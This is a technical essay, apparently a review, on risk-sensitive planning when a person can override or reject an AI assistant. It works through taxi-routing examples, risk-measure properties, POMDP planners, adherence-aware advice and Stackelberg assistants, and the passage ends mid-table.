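The example of the taxi with two routes shows the gap once the passenger can override the taxi's choice, with a penalty of 1. The four sensible plans are below, with averages for a taxi that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the passenger being tolerant.

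| Default route | Who overrides | Tolerant | Cautious | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | nobody | 34 | 50 | 35.6 | 50 |
| Risky | cautious type | 34 | 41 | 34.7 | 41 |
| Safe | nobody | 36 | 40 | 36.4 | 40 |
| Safe | tolerant type | 35 | 40 | 35.5 | 40 |

A coordinator working for a worst-case taxi looks only at the last column. The lowest figure there is 40, and both plans with the safe default achieve it, so the coordinator is indifferent to whether the tolerant passenger overrides. The passenger prefers to override because doing so lowers her score from 36 to 35. The plan in which nobody overrides therefore solves the coordinator's problem but is not an equilibrium, which contradicts the theorem as stated.

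Other cautious taxis have the same problem. With one passenger in ten cautious, a taxi that uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the worst-served 10% also scores both safe-default plans at 40. With CVaR over the worst-served 20%, tolerant passengers make up half of the group being averaged. The plan with the override then scores 37.5, compared with 38 without it, so the coordinator prescribes the override. Value at risk at the 20% level gives a worse result. It ignores the cautious tenth, so the coordinator accepts a risky default that nobody overrides, and a cautious passenger is left at 50 when she could have had 41.

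The proof needs *strict* monotonicity, meaning that the score must fall if costs fall in some cases and rise in none. Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018) prove a similar general result in *Risk averse stochastic programming*. If a decision-maker chooses the best action separately in every circumstance, the combined plan is optimal under any monotone risk measure. The converse, that an optimal plan must be best in every circumstance, requires strict monotonicity.

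Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018), in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs*, give a counterexample much like the taxi's, in which a planner minimises the worst cost across two branches of events. One branch costs at least 4 whatever the planner does, so a plan that costs 2 in the other branch still counts as optimal, even though a cost of 1 is possible there. They also show that a coherent risk measure is strictly monotone exactly when the pessimistic probabilities behind it never give any outcome zero weight. The worst-case taxi doesn't meet this condition because it gives tolerant passengers zero weight. CVaR is not strictly monotone either, except at the level where it becomes the plain average.

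A tie-breaking rule can save the theorem. Starting from any best plan, we keep the machine's responses fixed and give every type her own best response to them. By plain monotonicity, this does not raise the coordinator's score, so the new plan is also a best plan. The machine cannot improve on it alone because no plan scores lower, and no type can because each already plays her best response. So at least one of the coordinator's solutions is an equilibrium if best responses exist.

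Changing the taxi's risk measure slightly also removes the tie. If the taxi's score is 99% the worst case and 1% the average, the safe default scores 39.955 with the tolerant type's override and 39.964 without it. A plain average has no such ties as long as every type has a positive prior probability. If the manufacturer gives a type zero probability, her actions don't affect the average, so the coordinator may prescribe anything for her.

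### Equilibria that no planner would choose

The converse of the theorem is false even for an averaging taxi. Suppose the taxi picks its default at the same time as the passenger decides whether to send a signal, and sending a signal lowers the payoff by 1 even if it matches the default. The passenger is again tolerant with probability 0.9.

In one possible convention, the taxi defaults to the risky route and cautious passengers override it, for an average score of 34.7. Neither type of passenger can gain by acting differently. If the taxi switched to the safe route, tolerant passengers would score 36, and cautious ones would still take the penalty for signalling and score 41. The average would be 36.5, which is worse than 34.7, so the taxi keeps the risky default.

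Under the opposite convention, the taxi defaults to the safe route and tolerant passengers override, for an average of 35.5. The tolerant passenger overrides because she prefers 35 to 36. If the taxi switched its default, she would still score 35, but the cautious passenger, who expects the safe route and stays silent, would score 50. The average would again be 36.5, so the taxi keeps the safe default.

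Both conventions are equilibria, but the coordinator would choose only the one that averages 34.7. Moving from one to the other requires the taxi and the passengers to change together, and the equilibrium conditions cover only changes by one party. Nayyar and colleagues describe an older method from control engineering that improves one controller's strategy at a time until none can do better alone, and they note that the result is generally not the best for the team.

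The order of moves matters. In the 2017 example, the passenger watches the taxi and then decides whether to override. If she always gives her best response to what she sees, a risky default leads to an average of 34.7 and a safe one to 35.5. An averaging taxi that anticipates this takes the risky default, and the worse convention disappears. A worst-case taxi compares worst cases of 41 for the risky default and 40 for the safe one, and takes the safe default. The tolerant passenger then overrides because she does better that way, so the coordinator's faulty solution disappears as well.

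This relies on an assumption that the equilibrium definition leaves out. Suppose a cautious passenger's strategy is never to override a risky default. The taxi would expect a score of 35.6 from the risky default and 35.5 from the safe one, and would choose the safe one because lower scores are better. Both inequalities in the definition hold, because she never has to act on her plan. If she did face a risky default, she would override it, since that would cut her score from 50 to 41. Game theorists exclude such empty threats by requiring *subgame perfection*, which means strategies must remain best responses from every point in the game onwards. Capponi and colleagues leave this refinement to future work.

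The override they describe is also less efficient than it could be. In their example, both types want the same road until a fork in the third period, where a passenger of either type signals which way to go. Her signal reveals her type completely, so she never needs to send another. With both types signalling, the scores are 35 and 41, but one type is signalling for a route the taxi would have taken anyway. If that type stayed silent, the taxi could infer her type from the silence, and she would avoid the penalty for signalling.

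### Risk measures that break the assumptions

The mean-variance criterion is not monotone, which can matter for the theorem if the machine uses it but not if the passenger does. Capponi and colleagues invoke the monotonicity of both parties' measures, but the proof needs only the machine's. For the passenger, it compares two scores she has already calculated, so how she calculated them makes no difference.

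If the *taxi* applies mean-variance to the passengers' scores, the theorem fails in a way that no tie-breaking rule can fix. Suppose the taxi adds twice the variance across types to the average. With the safe default and no signals, the scores of 36 and 40 give 36.4 + 2 × 1.44 = 39.28. If the coordinator tells the tolerant passengers, who are nine in ten, to send a pointless signal for the safe route they already take, their score rises from 36 to 37. That is closer to 40, so the taxi's total drops to 37.3 + 2 × 0.81 = 38.92, the lowest of any plan without randomising. But any tolerant passenger would gain by staying silent, so this plan is not an equilibrium.

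Expected disutility, E[g(Z)] with g convex and non-decreasing, is not in general a convex risk measure, because it lacks translation invariance, although Capponi and colleagues state that it is one. With g(z) = exp(0.05z), a certain journey of 30 minutes scores 4.48. Five more minutes raise the score to 5.75, an increase of 1.27 instead of 5. The proof of the theorem still holds, since expected disutility is monotone, but scores are no longer comparable between passengers. A less cautious passenger with g(z) = exp(0.02z) scores the same certain half hour at 1.82. A taxi that averages the passengers' scores would therefore count that half hour about two and a half times as heavily for the more cautious passenger, though neither faces any risk. The entropic measure avoids this by taking a logarithm and dividing by the parameter, which returns 30 for both.

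### Plans that look wrong halfway through

Even when the theorem holds, someone has to find the coordinator's best plan. Dynamic programming relies on the principle that the rest of the best plan is still best when the time comes to carry it out, but this is not true under many risk measures.

Suppose the journey begins with a stretch of road that takes 10 or 50 minutes with equal probability. The taxi then chooses between the same risky and safe routes as before. The risky route averages 30 minutes with a variance of 400, and the safe route averages 35 minutes with a variance of 100. The passenger uses the mean-variance criterion with θ at 0.015, and the taxi knows this, so neither has private information. The four plans have the following scores at the start of the journey.

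| After a quick start | After a slow start | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Risky | 60 | 800 | 72.0 |
| Safe | Safe | 65 | 500 | 72.5 |
| Safe | Risky | 62.5 | 556 | 70.8 |
| Risky | Safe | 62.5 | 756 | 73.8 |

The best plan is to take the safe route after a quick start and the risky one after a slow start. The safe route is slower on average, so taking it after a quick start brings those journey times closer to the slow ones and reduces the spread. But once the passenger reaches the junction after a quick start, the slow journeys are no longer possible. She now scores the risky route at 36 and the safe one at 36.5, so she wants to switch to the risky route. Backward induction uses this later comparison at both junctions, so it produces a plan that scores 72.0 instead of the best plan, which scores 70.8. If changing the route carried an override fee of 1, she would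 keep to the original plan, because switching is worth only half a minute to her.

A risk measure that avoids such reversals is *time consistent*. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the standard definition. Suppose two plans have the same loss today, and the first scores no worse than the second from tomorrow onwards, whatever has happened by then. The first plan must then also score no worse today.

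Few of the familiar risk measures allow a score to be built up stage by stage. Pichler and colleagues cite a theorem about coherent measures that depend only on the probabilities of the costs. If a planner applies the same measure at every stage, only the average and the worst case allow this. CVaR therefore fails at every level between those two. The entropic measure does allow it, but it is not coherent.

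Capponi and colleagues warn in their conclusion that the coordinator's problem loses the Markov property when risk cannot be divided up between periods. They illustrate this with heavy traffic that persists from one hour to the next, but the problem can also arise without persistent traffic. In the example above, the time on the first stretch does not affect the later roads, and the problem arises because the plan reacts to how the journey has gone so far. Their simulations use backward induction with the mean-variance criterion. This is sound as long as the route does not depend on past delays, because the variances of independent stretches then add up.

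The machine's uncertainty about the passenger raises a similar problem. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study a planner who does not know the transition probabilities and applies a risk measure to that uncertainty. They examine which measures allow dynamic programming over the states alone. A taxi is in much the same position as this planner, since passengers of different types respond differently to what it does. Among monotone measures that depend only on probabilities, only the worst case and the best case allow such dynamic programming when the unknown transition probabilities stay fixed. The average also allows it if they are drawn afresh at every step.

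Their example shows why the average fails. A process gives a reward of 1 at each step and continues with an unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each reward is worth half as much as the one before. The true average value is 1.386, but the step-by-step equation gives 1.347. If the process is still running, the unknown probability is more likely to be high, but the state "still running" does not record this evidence. Like that probability, a passenger's type stays fixed during a journey, so the taxi has to include its belief about the type in the state, which is enough for an averaging taxi with risk-neutral passengers.

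### Enlarging the state or changing the measure

One repair is to keep the passenger's risk measure and add the time already spent to the state. The variance of a journey time Z is the smallest value of E[(Z − m)²] over all numbers m, so minimising the mean-variance score is the same as minimising E[Z + θ(Z − m)²] over both the plan and m. For any fixed m this is an ordinary average, so backward induction works on the enlarged state. In the junction example, the best m is 62.5. After a quick start, the safe route scores 51.1 and the risky one 53.6. After a slow start, the risky route scores 90.6 and the safe one 94.1. Backward induction now finds the right plan, which is to take the safe route after a quick start and the risky one after a slow start, with an average score of 70.8.

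The same method works for a coordinator with an averaging taxi. It gives an ordinary POMDP whose state includes the time spent and the passenger's hidden type, with a separate m for each type. This makes the state larger and requires a search over every combination of the m's.

CVaR allows a similar trick, but a popular shortcut that replaces the accumulated cost in the state with a changing risk level is unsafe. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) constructs a problem where the method predicts a CVaR return of 100 but chooses an action whose true CVaR return is 0. Such losses can be arbitrarily large. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that no single policy of this kind can be optimal for every starting risk level. In its example, the policy would have to take three different actions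 in the same state at the same current risk level, depending on whether the starting level was 25%, 50% or 75%. A taxi firm that reused one such policy for passengers with different CVaR levels would run into this problem.

Enlarging the state makes it possible to find the plan that is best at the outset, but a player may still want to abandon that plan later. The same problem arises in finance. *Mean-Variance Policy for Discrete-time Cone Constrained Markets* (2014) notes that it took almost 50 years to extend Harry Markowitz's 1952 mean-variance model from one period to several. Investors who follow the resulting plan still sometimes have reason to depart from it partway through. A client may therefore override a robo-adviser that commits to such a plan, even if it estimated her risk attitude correctly. The theorem allows this because it applies to strategies evaluated only at the start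 of the game, but subgame perfection would rule it out.

The other repair is to build a new risk measure step by step. A *nested* risk measure scores the last step first, adds that score to the cost of the step before, scores the sum, and continues back to the start. *Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems* (Fan and Ruszczyński, 2014) derives dynamic programming equations for a broad class of time-consistent measures on controlled processes. With such a measure, the passenger has no reason to change her mind, except in ties like those Shapiro and Ugurlu found, which can occur with nested CVaR too.

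The drawback is that a nested measure captures a different quantity from an ordinary risk measure of the final cost. *Time-Consistent Risk Measures for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2017) describes it as well known that most ordinary measures of this kind cannot be rewritten in nested form. Suppose a trip has two independent stretches, and each takes 20 minutes with probability 0.9 and 70 minutes with probability 0.1. The worst 10% of trips average 95 minutes. Nested CVaR at the same level assigns 70 minutes to each stretch and 140 to the trip, but a trip takes 140 minutes only when both stretches are slow, which happens one time in a hundred. A passenger who says she worries about her worst 10% of journeys probably does not mean this, and a taxi that used the nested measure would be far more cautious than she asked it to be.

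### Recent work on planning with hidden states

Planners for risk-sensitive POMDPs are recent, and most use a risk measure that keeps some form of backward calculation. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, use nested CVaR over future beliefs. At each step, their planner adds the present cost to the CVaR of what may follow. They adapt three standard planning algorithms to this objective and report lower tail risk than the risk-neutral versions on benchmark problems. They also prove bounds on the estimation error for two methods, but these bounds loosen quickly as the planner looks further ahead. For CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes, each further step can multiply a term in the bound by ten. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses new bounds on CVaR to evaluate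 a given policy faster.

The method of Pariente and Indelman averages the present cost over the hidden state, so it gives no extra weight to a small chance of serving the wrong type of passenger right now. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) does the reverse, applying CVaR to the present cost across the possible hidden states and taking ordinary averages over the future. Existing planners can then solve the problem by changing only how they calculate costs, and the factor of ten enters the error bound once instead of compounding.

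This second approach comes closer to the taxi's uncertainty about its passenger. If the whole route is one step, this approach leads to the same choice as applying CVaR to the passengers' scores. Over several steps, the passenger type that fares worst may change between steps. The sum of the separate CVaRs can then exceed the CVaR of the passengers' total scores, which is what the coordinator would minimise.

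These planners handle a single decision-maker, such as the coordinator. But each of the coordinator's actions is a list of prescriptions, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of types, as in the risk-neutral game. The version of nested CVaR planning with error bounds for the best policy has to try every action at every belief it reaches, and its running time also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

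## Is it enough to optimise the assistant against a model of the person?

The coordinator chooses the passenger's strategy as well as the taxi's, but a real taxi firm controls only its taxis, so it must either predict what passengers will do or ignore them. Designers of assistants can choose from three main procedures, which differ in what they assume about the person.

| Procedure | Assumption about the person | What the designer computes |
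|---|---|---|
| Optimise the task | She accepts whatever the assistant does or suggests | The best policy for a single decision-maker |
| Optimise against a fixed model | She follows a rule that stays the same whatever policy the assistant adopts | The assistant's best response to that rule |
| Solve the game | She adapts to the assistant's policy | Two strategies that are best responses to each other |

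A fixed model of a person can still include their reactions. A taxi firm might assume that cautious passengers override the taxi whenever it heads for the risky route. The model is fixed because the firm expects passengers to follow the same rule after it reprograms the taxi. The firm can then treat the passenger as part of the environment, like the traffic, and solve a single-agent optimisation problem.

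The first two procedures give the same policy if the person accepts everything, and in some other cases described below. The second and third agree when the fixed model happens to describe how she would respond to the resulting policy. This happened in the two-route taxi example with an override fee of 1, where an averaging taxi whose model had each type overriding the default she disliked chose the same plan as the coordinator.

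### The regret study of 2017

Capponi and colleagues compared three strategies for a simulated taxi on a small road network. The passenger's type was a mean-variance coefficient of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.2. The "machine-neutral" taxi ignored risk, treating the coefficient as zero. The "machine-average" taxi was given the probability of each type but drove without any input from the passenger. The "human-machine" strategy was the coordinator's plan, in which the passenger could override the taxi for a fee. They calculated each strategy's regret, which is its average score minus the score of a taxi that is told the passenger's type at the start.

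They varied the probability of one type from zero to one and split the remainder equally between the other two. The joint strategy always had the lowest regret and the machine-neutral taxi the highest. The machine-neutral taxi did tolerably well when most passengers had a coefficient of 0.01, which is close to zero, and badly when most had 0.2. The machine-average taxi's regret fell to zero when one type was certain. It was also lower when the 0.01 type was very unlikely than when all three were equally likely, because a taxi tuned to a coefficient of 0.15 suits passengers at 0.1 and 0.2 fairly well.

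This ranking follows from how the strategies are defined, because an optimiser with more options cannot do worse on its own objective. The machine-average taxi picks the route with the best average score, and the neutral taxi's route is among its options. The coordinator can do anything the machine-average taxi does by telling every type of passenger to stay silent. Only the size of the gaps is a finding, and Capponi and colleagues show it as curves for a single network. No human took part, and the simulated passengers overrode the taxi exactly when the optimal plan required it.

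The two-route taxi example shows how much the gaps depend on the setting. In the table below, p is the probability that the passenger is tolerant, and the passenger overrides only under the joint strategy.

| Strategy | Average score, p = 0.5 | Regret | Average score, p = 0.9 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type known from the start | 37.0 | 0 | 34.6 | 0 |
| Machine-neutral | 42.0 | 5.0 | 35.6 | 1.0 |
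| Machine-average | 38.0 | 1.0 | 35.6 | 1.0 |
| Joint, override fee 1 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 34.7 | 0.1 |
| Joint, override fee 3 | 38.0 | 1.0 | 34.9 | 0.3 |

Letting the passenger take part gains nothing when the fee is 3 and passengers are evenly mixed, but it removes nine tenths of the regret when the fee is 1 and most passengers are tolerant.

The study doesn't make clear whether the passenger can override the machine-neutral taxi. The formula for that taxi's regret includes an action by the passenger, unlike the formula for the machine-average taxi. If she could override the neutral taxi, the order of the two would no longer be guaranteed. At p = 0.9, a neutral taxi with overrides at a fee of 1 scores 34.7, which is better than the machine-average taxi's 35.6 because lower scores are better.

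The study also leaves out the most relevant comparison, a taxi that expects overrides and learns from them. That would be a fairer test of single-agent optimisation than the machine-average taxi, which is a best response to a passenger who never acts and so is based on a very poor model of a passenger who can override it.

### Good advice that makes things worse

Many assistants only make suggestions, which the person may reject. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that, in this setting, suggesting the best plan for the task can be worse than giving no advice.

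Their example has two choices in a row. Going left at the start ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right gives a reward of 1 and left gives −1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user goes left at the start, and would choose at random if she reached the second choice.

Suppose the assistant suggests right both times and she accepts each suggestion with probability a, independently. With probability 1 − a, she rejects the first suggestion and gets 0.5. With probability a, she reaches the second choice. There she goes right if she accepts the advice, and half the time if she doesn't, so her chance of going right is (1 + a)/2 and her average reward is (1 + a)/2 − (1 − a)/2 = a. The overall return is therefore

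(1 − a)/2 + a².

This exceeds 0.5 only when a is above one half. For any a between 0 and one half, the advice leaves her worse off than having no advice. The return is lowest at a = 0.25, where it is 0.4375. The first suggestion leads her to a place where she needs the second, which she will probably reject. A better assistant would suggest left at the start whenever a is below one half.

Dieckow and Murena call an assistant's policy "user-optimal" if it accounts for the user's habits and how often she accepts suggestions. They prove that if the assistant knows both, its advice never leaves her with a lower average return than she would get unaided. When it doesn't know them, it starts with a belief over possible users and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action. The update accounts for the fact that an action matching the suggestion may mean she accepted it or would have done the same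 anyway. The assistant then draws several possible users from its belief, works out the best advice for each, and picks one of those suggestions at random.

The experiments used simulated users who walk across a grid to a target, drawn towards some landmarks and repelled by others. When the assistant knew the user's preferences, user-optimal advice gave higher and steadier returns than task-optimal advice across 20 random sets of preferences, especially at low acceptance rates. When the assistant had to learn about the user on a map with strongly repellent zones, it matched an assistant with full knowledge at acceptance rates up to 0.3. With a user who moved at random, it did about as well as task-optimal advice. In the last test, where acceptance fell over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the critical moments.

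Mistakes about the acceptance rate did the most damage when the assistant greatly overestimated it. This may not hold elsewhere, because the two-choice example has the opposite pattern. In that example, overestimating a true rate of 0.3 as 0.8 lowers the return from 0.5 to 0.44. Underestimating a true rate of 0.8 as 0.3 keeps her on the left path, with a return of 0.5 instead of 0.74.

### Planning for partial adherence

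Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, had already worked out much of the theory for a known user. In their model, a decision-maker such as a doctor has a baseline policy, which is her current practice. At each step she follows the algorithm's recommendation with some probability, called the adherence level, and otherwise follows her baseline.

Finding the best recommendations is no harder than solving an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states and actions. The designer replaces each possible recommendation's transition probabilities and rewards with a weighted average of its own and the baseline's, using the adherence level as the weight.

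Recommendations that ignore adherence, or how often people follow them, can do arbitrarily worse than the baseline. In one example, a new treatment brings a small extra benefit but needs a follow-up that the doctor isn't used to giving. With rewards discounted by half at each step, current practice returns 0.5 and the new treatment returns 0.55 with perfect adherence. But recommending the new treatment does worse than current practice at every adherence level below 95%, and the return falls to 0.27 at about 48%.

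Recommendations that take adherence into account never do worse than the doctor's baseline, because the algorithm can always recommend what she already does. Their return also never falls as adherence rises, because the algorithm can reproduce the behaviour of a less compliant doctor by sometimes recommending the baseline.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also find that the designer can ignore partial adherence when adherence is close enough to complete, or when today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's situation, as with a series of unrelated patients. In the second case, the best advice is the same at every adherence level, although imperfect adherence still lowers the return. In a simulated machine-repair problem where the baseline was never to repair, the ordinary optimal policy remained the best advice at adherence levels of 88% and above. At lower levels, it lost up to 13.34% of the achievable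 return. With a more sensible baseline, the largest loss was 4.01%.

The acceptance rate alone is not always enough to choose the advice. Both models treat each acceptance as independent, but some people may follow all the advice and others none. In Dieckow and Murena's example, suppose a quarter of users always accept and the rest never do. The first group gets 1 and the second gets 0.5, for an average of 0.625. With independent acceptances, the same 25% rate gave 0.4375. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that their solution covers random adherence that is independent from one step to the next, but leave open whether it covers random adherence that persists across steps.

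Another problem arises when people reject advice because they weigh risk differently. Both papers score outcomes by the average return on the task. Dieckow and Murena's simulated users avoid certain zones because they dislike them, yet the score counts only the steps taken and whether the user reaches the target. If a passenger rejects the fast road because she dislikes uncertainty, this kind of assistant treats her preference as something to work around. Its advice is guaranteed not to lower the average return, but may still leave her worse off by her own risk measure. To extend the guarantee to a mean-variance passenger, a designer would have to optimise her score instead, which requires a larger state.

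### The case for a fixed model

Assistance in the single-agent sense has an advantage over the older approach of reward learning, in which a machine first estimates what the person wants and then acts on the estimate. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that an assistant that solves the whole problem at once can satisfy people's preferences better. Such an assistant can still learn first and act later, so it can't do worse if its model of the person is right, and it can do better by choosing when to learn. Suppose both routes share a first stretch and the risky one is closed on 40% of days, which the taxi discovers at the fork. A taxi that learns first asks every passenger her preference before setting off. One that plans the whole trip drives to the fork and asks only if both routes are open, which happens on 60% of trips.

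Shah and colleagues also showed that the best response to a fixed human policy is the solution of a POMDP whose hidden state includes the person's goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used this result to train an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. Only the person sees the house's blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier work on assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The person and the assistant both gain 1 for each correct block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

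A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task because most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the player's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves. With a simulated player, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158.

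Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of the player, using recordings of five people over 18 sessions. The two models that assumed players maximise their reward predicted real actions badly. One of these two had finished 79% of a house after three minutes, compared with 25% for real players. Models trained to imitate the recordings predicted actions much better but built too slowly. The best assistants came from a hybrid model that imitates people and plans ahead. This model had built 26% after three minutes. These results count against the assumption that people play equilibrium strategies, at least in a task as complicated as this one. If people don't play their best strategy when building alone, a designer has little reason to expect them to find the best joint strategy with a machine.

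They then tested the assistant with real players, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. The player model was based on recordings of people working alone or with a human expert, yet it was good enough to still work when the partner was an AI. But each player built only one house with the AI assistant, so they had little time to develop new habits around it.

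A fixed model of the person can allow for irrationality. *More Than Irrational* (2025) includes a person's imperfect memory and biases in the hidden state, and reduces the assistant's reward each time it intervenes. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) tested an assistant that advises on planning a day trip and managing stock without at first knowing the user's goals or biases. In simulation, its advice led to better results than learning the goals and then automating the task, and the results improved further when the assistant inferred the user's biases.

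The third procedure is also harder to compute, because the designer has to search over a strategy for every type of person as well. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, as the numbers of types and actions grow, no efficient algorithm can learn to guarantee more than about 63% of the best joint reward, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. They give algorithms that reach 63%, but the human has to follow one too, working out a good joint plan and changing it only rarely so that the assistant has time to adapt. POMDPs are also intractable in the worst case, but a designer solving a single-agent problem doesn't need the person to follow an algorithm.

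### When the person adapts

The main objection to a fixed model is that people change their behaviour when the policy changes, and data collected under the old policy may not show how. In the first section's override example, a passenger who stays silent on a single trip may speak up if the taxi will remember her choice. Suppose overriding the two-route taxi causes a cautious passenger 12 minutes of nuisance and gains her only 10 minutes. The firm's records then contain no overrides, and if nine in ten passengers are tolerant, the best response to those records is to take the risky route every time.

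If the firm announces that its taxis will remember any override, cautious passengers who make two trips start overriding, and the average over all passengers falls from 71.2 to 70.4 for the two trips. The firm could not have predicted this from its records, however many trips they covered, because it would have needed a model of why passengers don't use the override.

Advice can also change adherence. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field study at the online retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm recommended box sizes and warehouse workers often overruled it. Researchers changed the recommendations for orders where they expected a worker to disagree. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. A model with a single fixed adherence level would have missed the drop in overruling. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's extension, in which adherence depends on the recommended action, can capture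 some of that drop, but it can't represent a worker who trusts the system more after a month of good suggestions.

People may also still be learning what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers this case, in which a person's early choices are a poor guide to her later ones.

Solving the game still requires a model of the person, but the assumptions are about what she is trying to achieve and how well she reasons, rather than what she does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues fix the sequence of her preferences before play begins, and prove fundamental limits on learning if her preferences can respond to what has happened so far.

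### An assistant that commits first

Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, study a model between the second and third procedures. The person and the AI have the same reward but disagree about how the world works, and the AI is right. The AI commits to a policy, and the person chooses her best response given her own beliefs. This is a Stackelberg game with the AI as leader. Their motivating example is a driver who overweights rare events and so takes the wheel from a self-driving car when she shouldn't.

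The first taxi example fits this model. The fast road averages 25 minutes, and the back road always takes 30. Suppose the passenger believes the fast road jams every other day instead of every tenth, so she expects it to take 45 minutes. She can insist on the back road, which counts as 5 extra minutes. A taxi that assumes she shares its beliefs plans to take the fast road, and she overrides it, for a total of 35 minutes. A taxi that knows her beliefs can take the back road from the start, for a total of 30.

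The taxi can do better still by mixing the two. Suppose she knows how often it takes the fast road but must decide whether to override before she learns which road it has picked today. If it takes the fast road on a share q of days, she expects 30 + 15q minutes without an override and the equivalent of 35 minutes with one, so she does not override as long as q is below one third. With q just under one third, the true average is about 28.3 minutes.

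| What the taxi does | True average cost |
|---|---|
| Fast road, if she never overrode | 25 |
| Fast road on just under a third of days | 28.3 |
| Back road every day | 30 |
| Fast road, which she overrides | 35 |

Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the main cases always rank in the same order. The best joint policy is at least as good as the AI's best committed policy, which is at least as good as the policy the AI would choose by assuming that the person shares its beliefs. As in the regret study, this follows from the definitions, so they also try to bound the loss. If the AI wrongly assumes shared beliefs, it loses at most 2d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and d is the largest total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities. With γ at 0.9, the bound is 200d, while the total reward can never exceed 10. The bound is informative only when d is below 0.05.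 In the taxi's case, the two estimates of the chance of a jam would have to differ by less than 2.5 percentage points.

The best committed policy is also hard to compute. The person's action today depends on what the AI has committed to do later, so the current state doesn't contain all the information needed to choose the AI's best action. Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Their approximate method works backwards from the final step. At each state, it takes each action the person might choose and finds the best mixture of AI actions that makes that action her best response. It then selects the best of these mixtures. In two simulated tasks, one of them a driving task, the person could override the AI but incurred a penalty for doing so. The method earned much higher rewards in these tasks than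 ignoring her beliefs did.

Those results assume the AI knows exactly what the person believes. An earlier working paper, *Multi-view Sequential Games* by Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017), reports experiments in which the AI could be useful without an accurate model of her.

The model also assumes that any disagreement is the person's mistake. A passenger who judges the roads by the worst 20% of her journeys gives them the same scores as the passenger with the false belief, although she is right about the traffic. The taxi would steer her in the same way, and each day on the fast road would make the policy worse by her risk measure. The drop from 30 to 28.3 minutes benefits only a passenger who cares about the average. The override fee makes the steering possible because it stops her from objecting to a policy she dislikes only a little.

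Dimitrakakis and colleagues describe the best response as where a person ends up after adapting to the AI's policy. They don't claim that people calculate it. On this reading, the Stackelberg policy suits a passenger who has ridden often enough to know how the taxi behaves. For her first few trips, a fixed model fitted to other newcomers may predict her choices better.

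## Which outcome is reached when several equilibria exist?

A person and a machine can get stuck in the worse of two equilibria, as with the taxi's two override conventions. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which one they reach. Their attitudes to risk can influence the outcome, because a party unsure what the other will do faces a gamble even when the task itself involves no chance.

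### The better outcome and the safer one

Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) study this in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, using a small game in which two players each choose action A or B. The numbers below are payoffs to the player choosing the row, so higher is better, unlike the costs in earlier sections.

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
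| Choose A | 4 | 0 |
| Choose B | 3 | 2 |

If both choose A, each gets 4 and would get only 3 by switching alone. If both choose B, each gets 2 and would get 0 by switching alone. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. The A equilibrium is *payoff-dominant*, meaning that it gives every player more than the other equilibrium does. In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its action is the better choice against a player who is equally likely to choose A or B. Against such a player, A averages 2 and B averages 2.5, so B is risk-dominant. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed these ideas in a 1988 book on choosing between equilibria. Despite its name, risk dominance does not depend on the players' risk attitudes, since the test compares plain averages.

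Let x be the probability that a player assigns to the other choosing A. The player's expected payoff is then 4x from A and 3x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + x, from B. A risk-neutral player should choose A only if x is above 2/3. This best-response threshold is how confident the player must be that the other will cooperate for A to be worth choosing.

A risk-averse player needs more confidence. Mohammadi and colleagues use the entropic risk measure, (1/β)·log E[exp(βZ)], where a negative β expresses risk aversion because Z is now a payoff. With β at −0.5, A scores higher than B when

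x·e⁻² + (1 − x) < x·e⁻¹·⁵ + (1 − x)·e⁻¹.

Collecting terms gives 0.632(1 − x) < 0.088x. The risk-averse player therefore chooses A only if the odds that the other will choose A are better than about 7.2 to 1, a probability of 0.878. The risk-neutral player needs odds better than 2 to 1. If both players put the probability that the other will choose A at 0.8, the risk-neutral player chooses A, which averages 3.2 against 2.8 for B. The risk-averse player chooses B, which scores 2.76 against 2.35 for A.

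The same calculation works for the other risk measures in the first section, adapted to payoffs.

| How the player scores an uncertain payoff | Confidence needed to choose A |
|---|---|
| Entropic, risk-seeking (β = 2) | 2.0% |
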